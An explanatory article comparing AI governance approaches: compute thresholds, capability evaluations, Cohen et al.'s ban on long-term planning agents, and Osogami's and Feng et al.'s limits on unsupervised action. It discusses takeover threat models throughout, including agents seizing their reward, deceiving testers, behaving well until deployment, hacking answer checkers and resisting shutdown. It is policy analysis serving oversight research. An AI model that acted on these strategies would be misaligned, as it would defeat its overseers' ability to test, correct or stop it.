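# Should AI governance target autonomy and planning, or raw capability?

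## Capability, planning and autonomy as targets for rules

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns catastrophic risks, in which an advanced AI system helps someone cause mass casualties or people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the system. Anyone drafting a rule against these risks has to decide whether it applies to systems that can do dangerous things or to systems that plan toward outcomes and act without supervision.

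Capability, planning and autonomy overlap a lot in practice, but they are different properties, and a rule aimed at one can easily miss a system that has only another. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question about software. Once a developer connects it to a browser and a code interpreter, it can also write and run the software. A rule that covered the connected system because it is "more advanced" would treat the three properties as one.

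### Definitions

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone prompts it well and gives it suitable equipment, regardless of who sets the aim. A model that can find an exploitable flaw in banking software has that capability whether the request comes from a thief or the bank's own security team.

In *search over outcomes* (also called runtime consequentialist search), a system generates possible actions while it runs, predicts the results of each, and picks an action based on those results. In the standard mathematical form, the system assigns a value V(o) to each outcome o, estimates the probability P(o | a) that action a leads to o, and takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of P(o | a) × V(o) over all outcomes. Chess engines use a two-player version. With about 30 legal moves in a position and 30 replies to each, an engine that looks one move ahead for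 each side has about 900 positions to score. It assumes the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, and plays the move that leaves it in the best position after that reply. Real engines look much further ahead and skip most of the possible sequences of moves.

*Planning* is search over outcomes applied to sequences of actions. Planners differ in how far ahead they look. *1.5 Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, describes planners with a fixed number of stages (a doctor who orders a test and then chooses a treatment), a finite but unknown number (an agent finding its way to a location, ignoring what happens after it arrives) and an infinite horizon. Horizon length matters for regulation because the best-known proposal for restricting planners applies only to those with long horizons.

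*Autonomy* is how long and how freely a system acts without a person approving its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision. Given the same model, tools and environment, a developer can make the system ask for approval before every step or never ask.

*Affordances* are the tools, permissions and access through which a system can affect the world, such as a web browser, a bank login or control of a valve. An *agent* is a system that pursues goals by taking actions and adjusting them to what it observes. According to the legal analysis *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the user of an AI agent now on the market sets the goal and the system determines the means.

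### How the properties come apart

A chess engine plans very well but has almost no autonomy in the world, because it returns a move and a person decides whether to play it. A thermostat switches the heating on and off for years without anyone approving each step, yet it does no planning. It only compares a temperature reading with a setting, without predicting what will happen if it switches.

Autonomy and affordances also separate. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of sums with no supervision. They compare it with an agent that has many tools and keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. (Their word for what the second agent has more of is "agency", which is close to affordances as defined here.)

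Capability and autonomy are probably the easiest pair to confuse. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives every system two ratings, one for what it is technically able to do and one for what the company allows it to do. They compare this to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs sign-off. They applied the framework to a data engineering agent already in use, rated its capability high and deliberately held it to a lower level of permission.

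The separation has limits, though. In the same framework, the capability rating caps the permission rating, since it makes little sense to give an open-ended job to a system that cannot plan one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The autonomy scale in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) runs from systems that perform a single automated task to systems that perform a range of them, so it seems at least partly to measure breadth. A thermostat would rank near the bottom of that scale even though it needs no supervision.

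### Carlsmith's three properties

The standard statement of how such properties combine into a danger comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considers systems that have all of the following:

- Advanced capabilities. The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
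- Agentic planning. The system makes plans and executes them in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

The argument needs all three properties. A system that plans by comparing results has a reason to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference, because these make most objectives easier to reach. It needs strategic awareness to recognize this, and advanced capabilities for its attempts to matter much. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it cannot represent the consequences of being switched off. A translation program might be superhuman at translating but have no objective that more power would help it reach.

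Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because it makes a failure harder to correct. Contamination from a nuclear accident is difficult to clean up, but a capable system with the wrong objectives might also work against the people trying to correct it. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to above 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

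If the danger requires three properties together, legislators can try to prevent it by limiting any one of them. They could cap capability, forbid developers to build planners, or restrict what a system's model of the world contains, roughly as AlphaGo's model is restricted to the Go board. Autonomy is not one of the three properties, and Carlsmith explicitly allows that a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agentic planner. A limit on autonomy would therefore leave all three properties in place but reduce the opportunities to use them.

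Carlsmith also does not assume that it is easy to tell whether a system is planning. He says unclear concepts in this area are one of the most likely ways that arguments like his could mislead. Unclear concepts are a more serious problem in a statute than in a philosophical argument, where they are tolerable.

### The central question

Carlsmith's argument describes one route to catastrophe, and he says there are others. The most obvious is misuse by a person with bad intentions. If a terrorist supplies the objective and does the planning, the AI system only has to contribute capability.

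The choice of regulatory target therefore depends on where most of the risk lies. If capable AI is dangerous because it searches over outcomes, rules should target planners, and developers could build very capable systems that do not plan under far fewer restrictions. But a ban on planners would leave much of the danger in place if capability is dangerous however a system acquires it, and rules should then target capability. The two approaches can overlap. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose stopping developers from building long-term planning agents, but only "sufficiently capable" ones, so their rule also needs a measure of capability.

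A further complication is which kind of planning is supposed to be dangerous. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, distinguishes planning toward a goal that a prompt supplies from what it calls Consequentialist Planning. A system that plans in this second way forms lasting preferences about the state of the world, carries them from task to task and chooses its outputs by how well they serve those preferences. A system with only prompted goals might plan how to get its user to a meeting on Thursday and, in another session, plan a scientific investigation, with no aim connecting the two.

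The essay argues that two well-known takeover stories depend on lasting rather than prompted planning. In one, a model fakes good behaviour during training to serve a long-term goal; in the other, a model seizes control of its own reward signal. If that is right, a rule against every planner is much too broad as a defence against those scenarios, because it would also cover a system that arranges meetings. Prompted planning could still be dangerous, because a malicious user can prompt a malicious goal, and the concern is then again what the system is able to do.

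### One model, three uses

Suppose that a user takes an interest in the control network of a power company, and uses the same model in three ways:

- Answer. The user asks how a certain type of software flaw could let an intruder into such a network, and the model explains.
- Plan. The user asks for a complete intrusion plan. The model writes forty steps, and the user carries them out by hand.
- Execution. The user gives the model a terminal and network access, and the model carries out the forty steps itself, adjusting when one fails.

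The plan and the execution could end in the same blackout. Four types of rule treat the uses quite differently.

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, such as the EU AI Act's figure of 10^25. Because the threshold depends only on training, the resulting duties apply to a model above it however the model is used, and never to a model below it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that much of the reasoning ability of current agents comes from inference compute, the computation a model uses while it runs. A long execution run might use thousands of times more inference compute than a short answer without changing the model's legal status.

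A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. This result applies to the model too, so a finding of danger covers all three uses, including an answer that the user could have found in a textbook. The result also depends heavily on what the testers try. Testers who only ask the model questions could pass one that writes mediocre plans but carries them out successfully by retrying whatever fails. Some protocols do look for this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) cites one, from the evaluation organisation METR, for assessing a system's capability to pose autonomy-related risks.

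Whether a ban on long-term planners covers a system depends on how the developer built it. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael K. Cohen, the proposal's lead author, discussed its definition of a long-term planner as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long horizon. If a model meets the definition and is capable enough, the developer may not build it, regardless of who would carry out its plans, so the ban rules out all three uses. But Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, and an imitator can write a forty-step plan much as it would write any other document. A banned system and a permitted one could therefore produce identical plans. Carlsmith draws a similar line, since he does not count a system that generates a plan unless it selects its output to promote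 its own objectives.

Language models don't fit this test neatly. Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" of human imitation and rather weak reinforcement learning (training by reward). The search may also take place outside the model when the system runs. Osogami describes controller programs that break a task into parts, use a language model for the individual steps and search over possible sequences. A regulator who inspected only the model could find that it imitates humans and miss that the whole system plans.

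Osogami's own proposal is to limit unsupervised action. The developer declares which actions an agent may take and the maximum number, T, that it may take in a row before a person intervenes. Regulators accept sequences of length T once there is enough evidence that sequences of length T − 1 carry very low risk. Osogami suggests counting actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software or interactions with physical systems and people, but not the individual words a model generates. Writing a document counts as one elementary action, so both the answer and the forty-step plan fall well within the limit. Carrying out the plan exceeds it. If the forty steps take 400 tool calls and T is 50, a person has to step in seven times before the job is finished.

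In this example, that person may be the attacker, who will approve every batch. The limit works better against a system that departs from its user's wishes than against a user who wants to cause harm. Zheng and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that give advice, which can indirectly worsen human decisions, from agents that fail by taking harmful actions themselves. A rule that begins at that boundary makes sense for someone worried about loss of control, but it comes too late for someone worried about what people will do with expert advice.

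In the table, a model or use is "covered" if the rule applies to it, whether the rule forbids it or only adds duties.

| Rule | Answer | Plan, carried out by a person | Execution by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Covered if training compute exceeds the threshold | Same as for the answer | Same as for the answer |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Covered if testers find the model dangerous in any use | Same as for the answer | Same, but testers may miss the danger unless they test with tools |
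| Ban on long-term planners | Covered only if the model is a sufficiently capable long-term planner | Same as for the answer | Same, and possibly covered if outside software adds the search |
| Limit on unsupervised action | Not covered | Not covered | Covered: a person must intervene after T actions |

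## The case for restricting AI systems that plan over long horizons

Michael Cohen wrote the proposal to ban long-term planning agents with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, and *Science* published it in April 2024. Cohen and colleagues start from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward and learns to choose actions that bring more of it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

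1. A developer gives an advanced agent the objective of maximizing its reward over a long period.
2. People control the reward, so at some point they may withhold it.
3. An agent that plans far better than people can work out that it would collect more reward if they were unable to do this.
4. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it gets the opportunity, and to deceive them if that helps.

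How far ahead an agent plans strongly affects whether it gains by seizing control of its reward. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per step, and after each step there is a 1% chance that people withdraw the reward for good. Over 10 steps the agent can expect about 9.6 units if it leaves people in charge, and 10 if nobody can interfere. Over 10,000 steps the figures are about 100 and 10,000. Suppose also that the agent can try to seize control of the reward at the outset, and gets nothing if it fails. Over 10 steps, trying raises its expected reward only if the chance of success is above 96%, while over 10,000 steps any chance above 1% is enough.

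The technical basis is an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. In his Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen listed its assumptions about the agent:

- It can form and check hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
- It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the physical process that delivers its reward would bring high reward.
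- Experimenting with that process is not extremely costly.
- Some course of action open to it would succeed in taking over human infrastructure.

The third assumption is probably the least obvious. The agent observes only the reward its designers send, not what they meant by it. If a computer sends a high number whenever the agent does something useful, the evidence fits both "useful work is valuable" and "a high number from this computer is valuable". A curious enough agent can tamper with the computer to find out which hypothesis predicts its reward. Once it controls the reward, its main remaining incentive is to make interruption less likely. That probability never reaches zero, and using more energy can always lower it a little further, so Cohen considers human extinction a likely side effect.

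The argument doesn't depend on reward in particular. People who can switch an agent off or change its goal are an obstacle to almost any long-term goal, so Cohen and his coauthors extend the argument from reinforcement learners to long-term planning agents in general. Cohen thinks wonderful agents of this kind are possible in theory, but that nobody knows how to build one.

Cohen also doubts that AI systems could supervise each other. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on a scheme in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones, in steps small enough that no overseer faces a much more powerful system. Cohen objects that if all of them are reinforcement learners, the strongest can take control and set every overseer's reward to the maximum. The overseers would only have to do nothing to receive more reward than people could offer.

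Shortening the horizon removes the incentive. In a design that Cohen calls Boxed Myopic AI, an agent works in a sealed room with one person and maximizes only the reward within the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent could do to the outside world affects that reward. But the agent could not interact quickly with the economy, which makes it a poor commercial product. LawZero's profile *Michael Cohen* says that in most of his research he looks for agent designs that break the assumptions behind his result, with some success.

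### Why passing a test would prove little

Testing a sufficiently capable long-term planner is likely to be either dangerous or uninformative, according to *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested* (2024), the press release summarizing the *Science* article. This is a problem for regulators, whose natural response to a suspect agent is to test it.

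Testing whether an agent would escape human control is dangerous if the testers give it a real chance to escape, because it might take it. If the chance is fake, the result depends on whether the agent notices. An agent that recognizes the test can work out that developers only deploy systems that pass, so it has a reason to behave well. Cohen expects testing with fake chances to work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail with the first systems able to recognize the tests. His claim is about systems more capable than present models, so how often present models recognize tests is a separate empirical question.

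Osogami describes two further ways for an agent to pass the test. It might act harmlessly until a fixed date after it is in use, or misbehave only when its supervisors are not paying attention. An agent following the first strategy wouldn't need to recognize that it was being tested.

The argument casts doubt only on passed tests, since a failed test is still good evidence of danger. It also applies only to tests of behaviour, and not to a method that could reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings. Finally, it assumes that the agent's goal extends beyond the test. An agent whose only goal is its score on today's test gains nothing by holding back until deployment.

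### What the ban would involve

Cohen would write his definition of a long-term planning agent into law. Because tests of a finished agent can't be trusted, regulators would use the resources that went into training to decide which planners are capable enough to ban. They would list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimate what resources and what kind of training could produce them. An agent built with that level of resources would count as dangerously capable without anyone having to run it.

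Training compute is the obvious proxy, but Cohen calls it crude. In the interview he put the level below which regulators could be confident of safety at 10 to the "20 something" FLOP, then said it might be 10 to the "30 something". Those figures are many orders of magnitude apart, so which systems a limit would cover depends heavily on an estimate that nobody has yet made well. Cohen partly anticipated Osogami's point that training compute doesn't measure ability gained while a system runs, because he would also forbid people to *run* planning algorithms with too much compute.

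Cohen and colleagues add mandatory reporting and controls on production because their ban has to work before a prohibited agent exists. A regulator would learn from the reports who has the resources to build such an agent, and the controls would restrict access to those resources. For developers abroad, Cohen suggests restricting exports of the relevant hardware or signing treaties with ways to verify compliance. He sees export controls and compulsory disclosure of companies' safety tests as useful steps if a ban is not politically feasible.

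He accepts that the ban would catch harmless systems, and would relax it as researchers learn to tell which agents would pass up a chance to escape. In 2024 he and his co-authors did not think any existing system was existentially dangerous, and found it very hard to predict when one would be. Companies have since moved closer to building the systems the ban would cover. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes commercial agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement.

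### Is the search itself dangerous?

Cohen's argument is about agents that try to control their reward. A more general argument is that searching hard for ways to reach a difficult goal is dangerous even if the system only writes down what it finds. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents this argument as a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

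Wentworth imagines asking an "oracle", a system that takes no actions, for a plan to cure cancer. Most possible plans would fail. He argues that most of those that would succeed involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost everything, and that most ways of acquiring power are hostile to human values. Specifying "gain power and use it" takes far less information than specifying what people care about. So a search that selects plans only for whether they would work will usually return a harmful one, whether a machine or a hospital carries it out.

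Having people read the plans and reject the bad ones may not work, because they might not recognize a bad plan and there may be far too many to read. Suppose an acceptable plan has to meet 30 independent conditions, and half of all working plans meet each one. Only about one working plan in a billion would then be acceptable, so asking the oracle for a hundred plans would almost certainly not produce an acceptable one.

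But that figure assumes that the search draws evenly from all working plans, and a real system may not. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* predicts that systems trained on large amounts of human writing will favour human-like plans. Their first hundred plans for curing cancer might look like research proposals, mostly mediocre, and few would involve killing people. Wentworth's argument applies better to a search strong enough to go beyond familiar plans, and curing cancer may require such a search.

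The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection in the comments. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The same argument is plainly wrong for chess, where programs search very well and harm nobody. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, but asked why curing cancer should be grouped with that rather than with chess. People are poorly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, so a machine might beat them at science, as it did at chess, while being less of an agent than they are.

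Some commenters replied that chess is safe because programmers can specify the whole space of moves, while a system that knows about the outside world could also consider drugging the grandmaster. By that test, proving a theorem is probably safe and founding a large company is not. Ngo found this plausible but still saw no reason for danger to begin at one particular level of difficulty. He was asking about the *first* system able to do a given task, which might be safe even if a very powerful agent would do the same task dangerously.

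Another commenter argued that an oracle's plan for a hard task can't be an ordinary document. Experiments give surprising results, and a plan that covered every possible result would be impossibly long. Even a chess program has to check the board again after each move. The oracle would therefore either fail, recommend running a reasoning system that responds to events, or ask for constant updates and issue one obscure instruction at a time. In the last two cases, the danger is in whatever does the reasoning, even if the system is called an oracle. The commenter allowed that enough fast trial and error might cure cancer without such a system.

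If that reply is right, a rule that lets AI systems plan but requires people to carry out the steps will give little protection on the hardest tasks, because the people will be following instructions they can't evaluate. This favours Cohen's approach of intervening when someone builds the planner.

### Hard science and "approximate consequentialism"

In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) try to identify which tasks require a dangerous kind of planning. They consider scientific projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. The people who commission such a project can describe the result they want but not the steps, and the obstacles are varied and new.

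A developer can't store a solution to every obstacle in advance, because there are too many and nobody knows what they are. A system that represents the desired outcome and works out solutions as obstacles appear is more efficient and generalizes better. Gillen and Barnett conclude that any AI able to do long-horizon projects will be "approximately consequentialist", meaning that its behaviour is well described as choosing actions to bring about an outcome.

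They define a purely consequentialist goal by a condition on probabilities:

P(success | actions, future state) = P(success | future state)

Some goals can be judged by the outcome alone, without knowing what the system did to reach it. "Cure the patient" is roughly such a goal. "Never lie" is not, because whether the system complied depends on what it said along the way. Many real goals combine both kinds, as in chess, where a player tries to reach checkmate while following the rules.

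"Approximately" is a substantial qualification. Gillen and Barnett don't claim that the system plans perfectly, and they say explicitly that it may have constraints. They describe its behaviour and expect its internal workings to be messy. They thought GPT-4 behaved like a consequentialist on tasks similar to those in its training, but often stopped doing so when it met a new kind of obstacle.

The argument that this leads to catastrophe has two further steps. The first is that simple constraints fail to restrain a capable planner. A system forbidden to state falsehoods can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. The second is that training an AI on its behaviour does not precisely determine its goals. If a developer penalizes an AI for hacking the program that checks its answers, the AI might develop an aversion to cheating, or it might form the false belief that hacking doesn't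 work. It would behave the same way in either case until it learned that hacking can work, which it could discover during a large scientific project because such projects involve learning a great deal.

### Goals that last and goals that end

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies to Gillen and Barnett, arguing that they have at best established that the system pursues some outcome in each training episode. The familiar takeover stories require it to pursue the same outcome in every episode. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother.

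A skeptic of this case can also argue that training should tend to remove lasting goals, because a preference that persists across all tasks would compete with doing well on the current one. On this view, any goal gives a system some reason to protect that goal, but other concerns can outweigh it. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people who want money don't, because they also care about other things.

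Commenters on the essay objected to this defence, arguing that a system that cares only about the current episode could build a second system without that limit, or hack its environment to prolong the episode indefinitely. Another commenter argued that "avoid causing harm" is itself a preference about outcomes that applies in every context. The author answered that harmlessness could filter the options a system considers without being an outcome it pursues. The commenter doubted that this difference mattered if the filter itself has to predict harm.

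Long tasks are a more serious difficulty, because a single scientific project may last for years. A system that pursues one outcome throughout such a project is a long-horizon planner even if the goal disappears at the end, and the essay's author agreed in the comments that sufficiently long training episodes increase the risk. Cohen's definition covers this case, since it doesn't require preferences to last from one task to the next. The essay therefore weakens the case for restricting systems with short tasks much more than for those with very long ones. It also weakens the argument about tests, because a system without lasting goals has less reason to fake good behaviour.

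### Useful AI without long-term motives

Carlsmith accepts much of the worry about long-term planners but doubts that developers need to build them. In a later review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith argues that the aim should be AI that follows instructions safely. This depends mostly on whether the system rejects actions such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. It can reject them as a person of firm principles would, without weighing their long-term results.

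Carlsmith thinks that relying on an AI system's aversion to rogue actions leaves more room for error than having it optimize the long-term future. If a powerful system optimizes the future for a slightly wrong goal, it can ruin everything. A flawed aversion causes disaster only if it fails when the system has a chance to go rogue. Carlsmith compares such an aversion to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes a person wouldn't.

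As evidence, he notes that when models deceived people or resisted shutdown in the cases known to him, they were mostly pursuing the task, a goal suggested by the prompt or some other goal that people could recognize. He had not seen especially worrying cases driven by strange long-term goals, though he warned that this could change fast. (He was about to join the AI developer Anthropic, and said he was speaking only for himself.)

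Gillen and Barnett's point about constraints is the obvious reply, and Carlsmith raises a version of it. A system with some long-term goals may look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest thing to the forbidden action that its principles still allow. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to refuse power. He also agrees that current methods are not fit for building long-term consequentialists that people would be happy to see optimize extremely hard.

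Carlsmith and Cohen therefore disagree less than they first appear to. They differ over a system that accepts a two-year project and has reliable principles about how to carry it out. Carlsmith would like developers to learn to build such a system, while Cohen would forbid a sufficiently capable one until someone can verify its principles, and he would not accept good behaviour in tests as proof.

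### Whether language models fall under the definition

Most of today's general-purpose systems began as imitators of human text. Cohen would exempt such imitators because, he argues, their output is only about as effective as that of the people they imitate, however much computation they use. But he thinks developers could plausibly retrain an imitator toward another objective and unlock superhuman abilities it had never displayed, so the exemption would have to end when the retraining begins.

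Developers already retrain models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. This is why Cohen counts chatbots as reinforcement learners, though weak ones. This training doesn't obviously make them long-term planners, since a rating usually rewards a single answer or conversation.

The classification changes if a developer rewards a model for finishing jobs that take days or weeks, because this training favours whatever produces good results over a long horizon. The model then increasingly resembles the agent in Cohen's argument. He would also restrict systems "explicitly designed" for long-term goals, but a developer could say that it designed a helpful assistant which learned to plan along the way. A workable statute would have to specify how much such training turns an imitator into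 a planner, and Cohen gave no figure in the interview.

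## The case for limiting how freely AI agents may act

To enforce Cohen's ban, a regulator would have to decide whether a developer had built a long-term planner, which is hard to judge for a retrained language model. Other proposals mostly avoid that question. They let developers train a model however they like but restrict how long it may act alone, what permissions it has and when a person has to step in.

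Osogami, a researcher at IBM, accepts Cohen's argument about planners and tests, but wants regulators to look at actions as well as training compute. Actions are easy to track because developers decide which actions an agent can take when they design it, and the operator can record each one as it happens.

### How the step limit works

Because people write the list of actions an agent can take, they can leave out anything that is catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action should be acceptable when an agent takes it once in normal circumstances. Osogami's examples include searching the web, using a software tool and generating a document. He thinks a few such actions in a row are not much riskier than one, but that nobody can be confident about thousands or millions of actions that a capable planner has chosen for their combined effect.

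This is why his limit, T, rises only one action at a time. He considers sequences of T actions "acceptable" (low existential risk) once all sequences of T − 1 actions have proved "strongly acceptable" (very low risk). An agent that reaches the limit before it finishes its task can consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

The mathematical justification uses an unknown danger score g(z) for each sequence z, where a score of zero or below means that the sequence is acceptable. Osogami assumes that the scores of two sequences never differ by more than the distance between them:

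|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

The simplest measure of distance between two action sequences is the difference in their lengths. A sequence of 20 actions is then one step away from a sequence of 19, so if every sequence of 19 actions scores −1 or lower, a sequence of 20 can score at most 0.

Taken literally, this distance implies that all sequences of the same length are equally dangerous, because the distance between them is zero. The argument works better if the score describes the worst sequence of each length. Osogami mentions distances that compare the actions themselves, but prefers length because regulators could apply it broadly. He claims only that there are more dangerous sequences among the longer ones, not that every longer sequence is more dangerous.

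The assumption also excludes sudden jumps in danger, but an agent might spend 19 steps collecting passwords and use them on the twentieth. Osogami accepts that only empirical study can show whether his assumptions hold for a particular set of actions.

Some other methods of limiting an agent's effects measure whether its actions make other states of the world harder to reach. Osogami objects that these methods require a program to observe the state of its surroundings, which is feasible in simple simulated worlds but not in the real one. Nobody can list the features of the world that would warn of human extinction. He therefore wants a permitted sequence of actions to be acceptable from any starting point that would normally occur without the agent.

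Under one version of the scheme, a developer or the company deploying the agent would file a list of the agent's permitted actions (the *action space*) and a limit on how many it may take. The filing would also explain how to count the actions and give evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as records of past use and validation tests. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. Different types of agent, such as those that control machinery and those that mainly produce text, would have different action spaces and limits. The agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. Osogami admits that this won't stop someone who deliberately removes the counter, and relies on legal penalties for that.

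### An ordering agent in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to restock its pharmacy. The agent can read stock levels, request quotes from suppliers and place orders of up to £500. Each of these actions is a call to outside software, and the filing limits the agent to 20 calls. Its reasoning doesn't count toward this limit and can run for any length of time.

One morning the agent has to restock eight drugs. Each drug takes four calls (one stock reading, two quotes and one order), so the job takes 32 calls. The agent stops after the fifth drug. A pharmacist checks the five orders and lets it continue, and it finishes the job with the remaining 12 calls.

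A limit that counts only outside calls doesn't cover the search that worries Cohen. Before its first call, the agent could compare a million possible sequences of calls and choose the best one. Under the same limit, twenty calls chosen that way might achieve far more than twenty chosen by a weaker system.

The count also doesn't reflect how much each call does. If the developer replaces single orders with an action called "submit order list", one call can order all eight drugs. If the action is "run this program", one call could place thousands of orders. Osogami argues that the action space must be specific enough for people to check each action, and that an agent is not ready for deployment until it is. Applied strictly, this requirement would exclude many agents that write and run their own software, so it may restrict developers more than the limit on length does.

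The safety evidence is a harder problem. If the hospital has recorded 10,000 runs of 19 calls without a serious incident, it can claim with 95% confidence that such incidents occur in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. That rate may be low enough for duplicate orders of paracetamol, but it is far too high for human extinction. The claim also assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it has so far. Cohen's argument about tests applies here too, since an agent waiting for a better opportunity would build up an excellent record.

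Osogami has a partial reply, because the limit restricts how much an agent can do before someone looks at its work, even if its record is misleading. He intends the scheme to slow the growth of autonomy and says that it doesn't fully solve existential risk. He presents it as a baseline for further research, to be used alongside limits on training compute.

### Splitting the work among agents

The hospital could replace its one agent with five, each limited to 20 calls. Together they could make 100 calls before anyone had to intervene.

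Osogami would count the calls jointly. When one agent passes its results to another, their actions form an *action graph*, a diagram linking each action to the ones that depend on it. Regulators would then apply the rule for sequences to the size of the graph, accepting graphs of N actions once they had enough evidence that all graphs of N − 1 actions carry very low risk. The five agents would reach a limit of 20 after four calls each.

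If one controller program runs all five agents, it can keep the count. Agents without a controller would have to report their actions to each other. This could work inside one hospital but becomes difficult when the agents belong to different companies. Osogami also describes agents that cooperate by chance, without communicating, and says he has no solution for that case.

### Mitchell and colleagues on full autonomy

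Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, share Osogami's concern that operations which look safe separately can combine into something harmful. They don't set a number of steps. They rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls, and want developers to stay below the top level:

1. Simple processor: the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
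2. Router: the model chooses between paths that a person wrote.
3. Tool call: the model chooses which function to run and what information to give it.
4. Multi-step agent: the model decides what to do next and when to stop, using functions that people wrote.
5. Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it, beyond any constraints set in advance.

The difference between the last two levels matters most for security. As long as developers control the available code, they can block whole categories of action, such as communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code could create a breach the developers never considered, or override a person's attempt to stop it.

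Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, based their analysis on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They identified 14 values that people associate with agents, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how increasing autonomy would affect each. They concluded that more autonomy increases the risks to safety, security and privacy, and brings both gains and risks for efficiency and usefulness. These are reasoned judgments about systems on the market, and the paper doesn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

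One historical example used to support limits on AI agents is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. The incident is good evidence for keeping a person between a missile warning and a nuclear response, but weaker evidence for limiting agents in general, because most mistakes are much easier to reverse.

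Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and would keep some human control even over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Feng and colleagues are slightly more open to full autonomy. They suggest it could be justified where human involvement demonstrably makes the result worse, perhaps because the information is too complex to follow, or where the agent works in a sealed environment.

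### Grading agents by level

Feng and colleagues' own scale has five levels, defined by the role left to the user. Applied to the hospital's ordering agent, they would look roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | What the ordering agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Looks up a price or fills in a form when the pharmacist requests it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and ordering with the pharmacist, who can take over any part |
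| 3 | Consultant | Runs the job and consults the pharmacist about preferences, but the pharmacist can't take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Stops only when it is stuck, lacks a password or reaches an order that needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Does the whole job, while the pharmacist can only read the log or use an emergency off-switch |

This scale and Mitchell's can rank the same system very differently. The example agent in Feng and colleagues' paper can run code, and they describe versions of it at all five levels. An agent that writes code but runs it only when its user says so would be at their lowest level, even though it has the ability that defines Mitchell's highest. A law that referred to "level 5 agents" would need to specify which scale it used.

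Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* to make the levels enforceable. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit evaluator, a working copy of the agent and a written case that it never exceeds a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. The certificate would cover a particular model with particular tools in a particular environment, so giving the agent a new tool could invalidate it.

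They also sketch a test in which the evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a pass mark. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level. One weakness is that an incompetent agent needs a lot of help, so it could receive the same low level as a very competent agent designed to wait for permission. The competent agent could become far more autonomous if its developer removed that requirement.

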